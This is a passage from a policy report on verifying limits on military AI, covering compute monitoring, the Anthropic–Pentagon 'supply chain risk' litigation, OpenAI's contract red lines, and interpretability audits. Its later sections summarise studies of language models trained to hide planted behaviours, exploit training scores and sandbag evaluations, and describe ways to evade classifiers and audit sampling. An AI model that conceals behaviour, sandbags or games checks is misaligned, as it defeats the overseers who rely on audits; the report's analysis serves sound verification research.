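The layers partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A state might alter the chips' design at the factory to defeat their security features, but an interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about such a change. Any of them could tell an inspector. Taps and sensors would still work if the chips' security failed, and signed statements from the chips could reveal small violations that sensors miss.

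The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which seems too generous for the three that rely on people, because a small, closely watched team could defeat all three at once. Suppose each layer has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. Six independent layers would catch it about 98 per cent of the time. If the three human layers succeed or fail together, the figure is still 94 per cent, but it falls to 50 per cent when only the human layers are operating.

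That last case is closest to what a government could have set up when the paper appeared. According to the paper, it will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers need ways to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only its declared work, and to detect data designed to fool the repeated training. They also need good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use, tamper-proof enclosures, and clusters that both sides trust. Expert attackers should then try to break the system. In early 2025, most of these problems were receiving little or no attention.

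### How soon data-centre checks could work

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that covering more of the world's compute would take one to three years of intense work. Their design resembles the sealed engagement records. A data centre produces hashes of its computations as it works, and the owner later takes the original data to a neutral data centre, where agreed programs test it for violations. The hashes could come from confidential computing or new network hardware. Harack and colleagues are wary of adding new features to AI chips, which would take years to spread, and think separate devices might be ready within months.

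*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* seems more optimistic. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although the vast majority of the methods it describes need years of research. Inspectors could make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

One of the more practical ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links internally but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

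The Oxford report rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, so the two reports appear to disagree, but much of the difference comes from their assumptions. *Mechanisms* assumes strong political will and accepts intrusive visits in place of technology. Its main examples concern where chips are, how large a training run is and whether a test of a model is genuine. Harack and colleagues want to verify detailed rules about individual computations, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, without exposing secrets. The Oxford report's assumptions are more realistic for military AI.

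Experts also disagree about whether the hardware can be made good enough for rival states. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### A drone's model needs very little compute

Even a perfect system for monitoring large clusters would miss the AI in a small attack drone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, has published estimates for training runs of up to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

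For comparison, YOLOv8n is a published model that finds objects in images and is small enough for a drone's computer. It has about 3.2 million weights and needs about 8.7 billion operations to process an image. Its developers trained it on a public collection of about 118,000 images. If training goes through the collection 500 times, and each image takes three times as many operations in training as in use, the total is

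118,000 × 500 × 8.7 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

| | Largest estimated training run | Drone-sized vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time on one chip doing 10¹⁴ operations a second | About 160,000 years | About four hours |

The large run uses more than 300 million times as much compute. The estimate for the small model is rough, but even if it were a thousand times too low, the large run would still use more than 300,000 times as much.

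An army could therefore train the drone's model on one chip, well below the threshold of thousands of chips for several months. It could also hide the work inside a monitored cluster. Three thousand chips running for three months provide about 6.5 million chip-hours. If inspectors can't account for 1 per cent of that, the missing time is enough to train some 15,000 such models.

Larger drones can carry larger models, but these can still be trained with a small share of the computing capacity of those 3,000 chips. Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has seven billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 8 × 10²² operations. This is less than a twentieth of what the chips could do in three months at the speed in the table.

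Lowering the threshold far enough to cover drones would mean monitoring ordinary computers, including gaming machines. Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale computing partly because checking it would be so intrusive, and they acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Once trained, a drone's model runs on the drone's own processor, where data-centre taps and sensors can't observe it, so inspectors would have to examine the drone itself.

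### Large models in military data centres

Compute monitoring is more useful when an army uses a large model to plan operations, analyse intelligence or advise commanders. Suppose two governments agreed that their headquarters would use only models that had passed an agreed set of tests. Inspectors could check how a developer trained each model and use the chips to verify that the headquarters was running the approved version. The parties could also ban certain training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that limits on weapons data might restrict large models built for military purposes.

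Such controls would be weaker after the initial training. Fine-tuning a finished model takes relatively little compute, and Harack and colleagues think fine-tuning is nearly impossible to control fully once copies of the model have spread widely. Running a model for a single headquarters may also take far fewer chips than the monitoring threshold. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might cover small-scale use of a leading model, but sensors and methods that rely on people probably wouldn't.

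All this assumes that the agreement covers military data centres. Governments often exempt defence from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption in the agreement would exclude most of the systems that a military commitment is about. It could also weaken the civilian rules, because a government could move chips to an exempt base and do forbidden work there.

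A cap on the number of exempt chips would limit the damage. At the speed used in the table, 20,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, or 3 per cent of the largest estimated training run. The army would struggle to train a leading model in secret. But it could copy one trained elsewhere and run it on those chips, so the cap would do little to enforce a promise about how commanders use AI.

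Harack and colleagues suggest a way to monitor chips at military sites without revealing the sites' locations. Inspectors and the army would check a set of chips together and seal it in a shipping container with tamper sensors. The army could then take the container anywhere, and it would send evidence of compliance through the army's own network. A rival might still locate it by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the sensors' response. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. If chips broke, the army might have to bring the container back for repair and another inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and it would not cover chips that the army never declared.

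To find undeclared sites, both *Mechanisms* and Baker and colleagues favour tracking chips from the factory over relying on satellites to spot buildings. Suppose a country has a register of one million chips and has secretly diverted 5,000. If inspectors ask to see 600 chosen at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. Tracking chips this way is probably the most convincing part of the compute approach, because it needs only a good register and access to the chips.

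A chip register works less well for chips sold before it began, or made in a factory that inspectors don't know about. A state could also rent chips abroad. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state that cheats may not need a single huge data centre. Forty sites with 5,000 chips each would provide 200,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, a site would need seven megawatts, which an army could plausibly supply at an existing base without attracting much attention.

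### A permitted model in a forbidden use

Inspectors who know which model a chip ran may still not know how the army used the output. For example, an officer might give an approved model a satellite picture and ask for the coordinates of every truck. The answer could help a relief agency find a stranded convoy or help an artillery unit attack one. The chip's signed record would be identical in both cases, because the model, question and answer are the same. Harack and colleagues make the same point about software flaws, which a model can find for someone who wants to repair or exploit them.

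*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted on an online forum, treats the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect. It assumes that rival governments won't trust commercial chip makers' attestation, and relies instead on network taps that hash all the traffic. Inspectors would later choose random samples, and the owner would have to put the original data for those samples through an information barrier. Because the data would include the model's questions and answers, the barrier's computer could detect an officer openly asking a model to choose targets for an attack without human approval.

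Random sampling is more likely to expose a long-running practice than a brief one. Suppose a headquarters sends a model one million requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and inspectors examine a random 1,000 of each day's requests. Their samples would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden request over a year, but only 26 per cent over a 30-day campaign. The inspectors would also have to recognise the request, and an army that expected an audit could word its requests neutrally, as in the truck example, and put the military purpose in a separate program.

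Whether a state has kept a promise of human control often depends on what happens after the model has answered. A data-centre record might show that a model sent a truck's coordinates to a headquarters at 14:02, but not whether an officer or another program then passed them to a gun.

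## Checking a company's limits on classified military use

A company that supplies a model to an army could, in principle, see things that no foreign inspector would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set limits on how the US military may use their models, and each would need a way to check whether the military respects them. The company would be inspecting a defence ministry that controls the classified network, decides who may enter it and pays the company. This ought to be easier than inspecting a rival state, because both sides are American and the company's staff can get security clearances. But a company has much less leverage than a rival state.

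### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude Gov for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

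In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

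Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

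Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He argues that an army faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over its lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, because commanders need to know before a battle whether the software will do a job. Amodei replied that Anthropic knew where its models failed and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations.

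The two positions also differ in how easily anyone could check them. Records could show whether Claude took part in any lethal attack without a human decision. Whether every use was lawful is a legal judgment, which the Pentagon's own lawyers would make first, and more uses can become lawful without any change to Claude or the contract.

### Where the case stands

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the first designation. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found no basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. The day after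 Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at a hearing in May, as Axios' *Government doubles down on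 Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

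The September ruling could affect other suppliers. A refusal trained into a model is one of the few limits that still work on a network the supplier can't see. If such a refusal can get a company excluded from defence work, companies have a reason to leave it out. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court brief in which seventeen former officials made a similar argument. The officials may overstate the effect, since the ruling allows but does not require the Pentagon to exclude a supplier, and the Pentagon could still accept refusals it had agreed to in advance.

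### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic has almost no view of how the Pentagon uses Claude. According to evidence that the government did not dispute before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a filing to the D.C. Circuit in which the company said it had no "kill switch". To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

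The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak, a journalist or another contractor.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in the memo justifying the designation that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government later told Judge Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that it feared Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude. At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, a Justice Department lawyer said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't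 aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for, and it offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden restriction. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The underlying worry is still reasonable, since any supplier could train a model to behave in a way that a customer's tests fail to trigger. In Judge Lin's view, the Pentagon's mistake was to treat this danger as unique to Anthropic.

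The Pentagon can't be certain what Anthropic trained Claude to do, and Anthropic has no way to find out how the Pentagon uses it. Anthropic's best defence in court was that it had no access to deployed models, which also shows that it could not verify compliance with its own red lines.

Two episodes suggest how hard it would be for a supplier to gain more access. An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to it, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in operations. By his account, the company had said that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to a red line. Such calls would have told Anthropic about a forbidden use before it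 happened, but a military would understandably refuse to call a contractor during an attack.

### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms.

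OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's three red lines are simpler and broader than the contract wording it has published.

| Red line | Published contract wording | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, consistent with applicable laws | What the user intended |
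| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Whether the rules required a human for that weapon, and whether one was in control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Whether the rules required approval, and whether a person gave it |

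The published wording does not stop OpenAI's model from directing a particular weapon if no rule requires human control of that weapon. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. But the published clause on weapons dates only one document, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, and a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle the point.

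OpenAI improved the surveillance wording after the first announcement. On 2 March it published an addition that covers personal data bought from commercial sources, and said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. But the addition also restricts the ban to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. To prove a violation, an inspector who found a million Americans' location records in the system would still have to show why they were there.

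### What OpenAI's checks would reveal

OpenAI says its arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It relies on running its models only in the cloud, on classifiers it operates itself, and on staff with security clearances. Anthropic had considerably less to rely on.

Because the models stay in the cloud, every request has to pass through a system that runs OpenAI's safety software. The Pentagon can't copy a model onto a drone and use it where the company can't see. If someone connected a model directly to a weapon, OpenAI would have a fair chance of noticing.

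OpenAI goes further and argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device itself. A drone does need an onboard model if it has to keep fighting after jamming cuts its radio link. But a drone with a working satellite link could send a picture to the cloud and receive a target a few seconds later, which is quick enough to attack a parked truck.

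Classifiers are programs that label requests or answers as permitted or suspicious. They would be good at catching a user who openly asks for something forbidden, but they would also flag many innocent requests. Suppose a military network sends 100,000 requests a day, ten of them forbidden. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones. If each took five minutes to check, the work would require ten or eleven full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also need permission to read the requests, and OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether its staff would have it.

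A request that looks lawful may not trigger the classifier at all. A targeting process could run like this:

1. The model describes every vehicle in a set of aerial photographs.
2. It picks out those that resemble a vehicle seen near a rocket launch.
3. It puts the matches in a table with their coordinates.
4. Another program, which OpenAI does not run, sends each row of the table to an armed drone.

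The first three steps are ordinary intelligence work and look the same whether an officer studies the table for an hour or nobody reads it. The decisive moment comes between the third and fourth steps. As with data-centre records, this is after the answer has left the monitored system. The company might see more if its model also operated the other programs, because the records would then show which tools the model used.

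The output can also be used for something far removed from the original request. An army might ask the model to label 100,000 photographs as "tank", "truck" or "ambulance", then use the labels to train a small model for its drones. If those drones attacked without human approval a year later, OpenAI's records would contain only the labelling. The contract might well permit this, since OpenAI's model never directed a weapon, but people who want the company's technology kept out of autonomous weapons would still object.

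Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps. An engineer who helps connect the model to a military system knows what that system is, and might hear that nobody reads the table. But a clearance does not give access to every secret programme, and the Pentagon decides which ones OpenAI's staff may enter. The engineers are also there to make the system work for the customer, so it is awkward for them to investigate how the customer uses it.

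### Who could act on a finding

If an OpenAI engineer discovered that drones were attacking targets from the table without human approval, she could report it to a colleague with the right clearance, but probably not to the company's whole board, and certainly not to the press. OpenAI could try to block further requests, but then a supplier would be interfering in a military operation, which is what Michael accused Anthropic of being able to do.

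The only remedy OpenAI mentions is terminating the contract, which it does not expect to have to do. Termination would end the company's involvement, but the Pentagon could switch to another supplier, and the drones might no longer need OpenAI's model.

The company would also have to consider the cost of a dispute. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures against it could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon has not threatened OpenAI in this way, and a company that caught a clear breach of an agreed term would have a better legal case than one still negotiating. But a supplier that has seen what happened to Anthropic may prefer to resolve a suspicion quietly, or to check less closely for breaches.

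### The request for a model that rarely refuses

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published Pentagon documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version (P00003) of a 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million.

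OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003. A Justice Department lawyer initially confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

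The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, and OpenAI's account supports this. They don't prove that OpenAI accepted it, which the Pentagon could settle by releasing the signed page. Even if OpenAI did accept it, the February paper came three weeks before the agreement on classified use, which may have different terms.

The request may have a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. An army has even more reason to discuss poisons and explosives. A low refusal rate could also be compatible with OpenAI's red lines. On the network with 100,000 requests a day, a model could refuse all ten forbidden requests and still refuse only 0.01 per cent of the total.

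Using the refusal rate as a target is risky. Engineers can lower it by teaching the model to distinguish forbidden requests from innocent ones, or by teaching it to refuse fewer requests of every kind. The second is easier, and the overall rate would not show which they had done, so an inspector would need to test the model on forbidden requests separately.

### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

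Three domestic bodies could examine classified uses that a supplier can't. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the department's records, could probably see the most. Investigators could compare Claude Gov's risk scores with the prompts, read the orders and question the operators. But the Inspector General Act lets the defense secretary stop an investigation involving operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, though Congress must then receive an explanation. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

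Congressional committees can hold hearings, demand classified briefings and withhold money, but they depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. In the Anthropic case, the law required Hegseth to explain to the committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had sent six identical letters with no such discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. The Pentagon had also bypassed its own rules, which called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

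Both failures became public because Anthropic sued. Courts can obtain documents and sworn statements, and they publish much of what they find. But they can act only when someone brings a case, and people harmed by a classified system rarely know enough to bring one. The courts in the Anthropic dispute were deciding whether the government could exclude the company, and neither examined whether the Pentagon had ever used Claude in a forbidden way.

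Courts also differ in how far they will question the military. Judge Lin quoted the Supreme Court's view that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". The D.C. Circuit was more cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

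These checks would do little to reassure a foreign state. Suppose Beijing announced that a Chinese AI company had monitored the army's use of its model, that a military auditor had checked the records, and that a person had approved every attack. Washington would not accept this as proof, because the company and the auditor both answer to the government they are judging. American courts and committees are more independent than their Chinese counterparts, but Beijing can't question their witnesses or see their classified evidence. An OpenAI engineer who showed Beijing that evidence without permission would be committing a crime.

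An inspector general checks whether an attack complied with US law and Pentagon policy, and a US supplier checks whether it complied with the contract. An attack could pass both checks and still break the Shenzhen understanding, if the two governments ever agree on what it requires.

Public information may even increase a rival's doubts. Nine months before Shenzhen, the Pentagon excluded a supplier that had refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth presented the dispute as a question of who makes military decisions. He may have had no plans to use the supplier's model, Claude, in autonomous weapons, but a Chinese official reading the court files couldn't tell whether he did.

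## Interpretability tools and models built to hide behaviour

The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude, yet it still feared that Anthropic might train a restriction into the model that those tests would miss. An inspector examining a rival's model would have more reason to worry, because the rival may want the inspection to fail. Interpretability tools examine the calculations that produce a model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools and describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. According to the survey, it isn't yet clear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses.

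Suppose two governments ban drones that select people as targets, and one of them gives inspectors white-box access to the vision model in its small attack drones, so they can see every weight and calculation. The inspectors want to know whether the builder has hidden a way of selecting people in the model.

### What each tool produces

A model processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list on. Interpretability tools read or change these activations.

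A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact about the input from the activations of one layer. To build one, the inspectors could run the drone's model on 1,000 images that show people and 1,000 that don't, and record the activations h each time. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make the score

s = w · h + b

high for the images with people and low for the others. (The dot means that they multiply each activation by its own weight and add up the results.) After that, the probe gives a score for any new image. It covers only the fact that the inspectors chose, and they need labelled examples of that fact to build it.

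A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few standard patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, or "feature", and each f is the strength of that feature for the image. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one image. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The output is a list such as "truck, strong; wet road, weak; person, weak". The names are educated guesses. The sum only approximates the activations, so it always leaves out some of what the model computes.

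Researchers use circuit tracing to diagram the steps that seem to lead from an input to a particular answer. They estimate how strongly each feature or component affects later ones and keep the strongest links. They can then test a link by replacing the activations at one point with those from a different image and checking whether the answer changes.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The inspectors might take the average activations for images with people, subtract the average for images without them, and call the difference v. They then add some multiple of it:

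h′ = h + αv

Steering changes the model's answer, and the inspectors compare the changed answer with the ordinary one. If the model's target score rises as α grows, the pattern for "person" probably influences how it chooses targets.

### What a finding can prove

If the inspectors find a feature that responds to people, they have not proved a violation, because a drone designed to avoid hitting people would need the same feature. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. SAEs may also add less than their lists of named features might lead readers to expect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods gave similar results on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data.

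Explaining a behaviour requires evidence of what causes it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a valid explanation as one that concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes falsifiable predictions. For the drone, an explanation might be that the "person" feature raises the target score through two later features. If so, the drone should stop selecting people when inspectors suppress the "person" feature, which they can test. But this explanation would not cover what the drone's other software does with the score.

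An interpretability tool's explanation of a model may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks that had learned simple true-or-false rules and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of how they worked. In every case, more than one circuit could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Inspectors from two countries could therefore study the same model competently and reach different explanations of how it works.

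Verifying a ban on a behaviour requires a stronger claim, that the behaviour doesn't exist anywhere in the model. None of the four tools can establish this. Probes find only what the inspectors thought to look for, SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and a circuit diagram covers one behaviour on the images the researchers tried. Steering can reveal a hidden behaviour, but if nothing appears, the inspectors may have steered in the wrong direction.

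### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers measure how well such tools work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors ran such a test with a language model that exploited the scoring system used in its training. They had trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but the test used only one model, and a team that knew the answer could not repeat the test.

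Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by building 56 models and using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is probably the closest of the 14 to what a defence ministry would fear. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, some with a weaker method and others with a stronger one.

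The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. The auditor audited each target 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target model's internals. A separate model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, and the agent read the results. The tools that read or changed activations all did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. Steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often described faults they didn't have.

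Sheshadri and colleagues also report averages for five internal tools, which show that these helped only with the easiest targets.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations displaying it | Weaker | About the same |
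| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations displaying it | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

On the hardest group, in the last row, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. The agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and none of the twelve raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points. A state that wanted to hide a model's behaviour would presumably train the model to conceal it at least as thoroughly as these researchers did.

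### Why good tools did not always help

Internal tools did sometimes help. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific laws. In one group, the agent found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight out of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those subjects until the bias appeared. The agent did better still with two of the tools that only prompt the model, succeeding in 15 runs out of 16.

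More often, a tool that gave accurate clues when the researchers tested it separately did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes. The agent left some tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where it had a basic tool for making the target continue a text, it never used the tool. It also relied too heavily on noisy tools. When it could read ready-made summaries from another auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often, and many of its questions pursued unproductive ideas from the summaries.

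The agent also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

An arms control agency choosing equipment would face the same gap, because a tool's accuracy in the laboratory is a poor guide to what an inspection team will find with it. Human experts might use the clues better than a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. That matters for one of the more ambitious ideas in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an AI evaluator trusted by both sides that examines a secret model without revealing anything about it beyond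 the result. *Mechanisms* acknowledges that the idea depends on favourable developments in AI. Each government would also need to be confident that no one had planted hidden behaviour in the evaluator.

AuditBench was in some ways easier than a real inspection. The agent knew that there was something to find, and it succeeded if just one of its ten guesses was correct. An inspector who made nine false accusations for every correct one would soon lose credibility. The benchmark also included no models without hidden behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. But the agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, whereas a real inspection could last for weeks.

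The results of such audits also depend on how openly the test model's output reveals the hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with a planted race or gender bias. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor found it through conversation (correlation 0.79). In *Pando* (2026), researchers trained language models to follow a simple decision tree and controlled whether the models explained their answers truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or outperformed every tool that examined the models' internals. A state with something to hide would not hand over a model that explained itself truthfully, so inspectors should give most weight to results from models that don't.

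### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

A state might instead claim that its model lacks a banned ability. Ordinary tests can't confirm this if the builder has trained the model to score below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether auditors could detect it.

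A red team prepared five language models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were honest. The red team could also give any of them odd but harmless habits, so that auditors who were too quick to accuse would make mistakes. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models.

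The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers, including a disguised copy of a model that it already knew to be honest. In the second phase it got two right. The results suggest that a skilled team with several weeks of working time could not reliably tell sandbaggers from honest models. They don't show that the team's methods were worse than guessing, because tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time.

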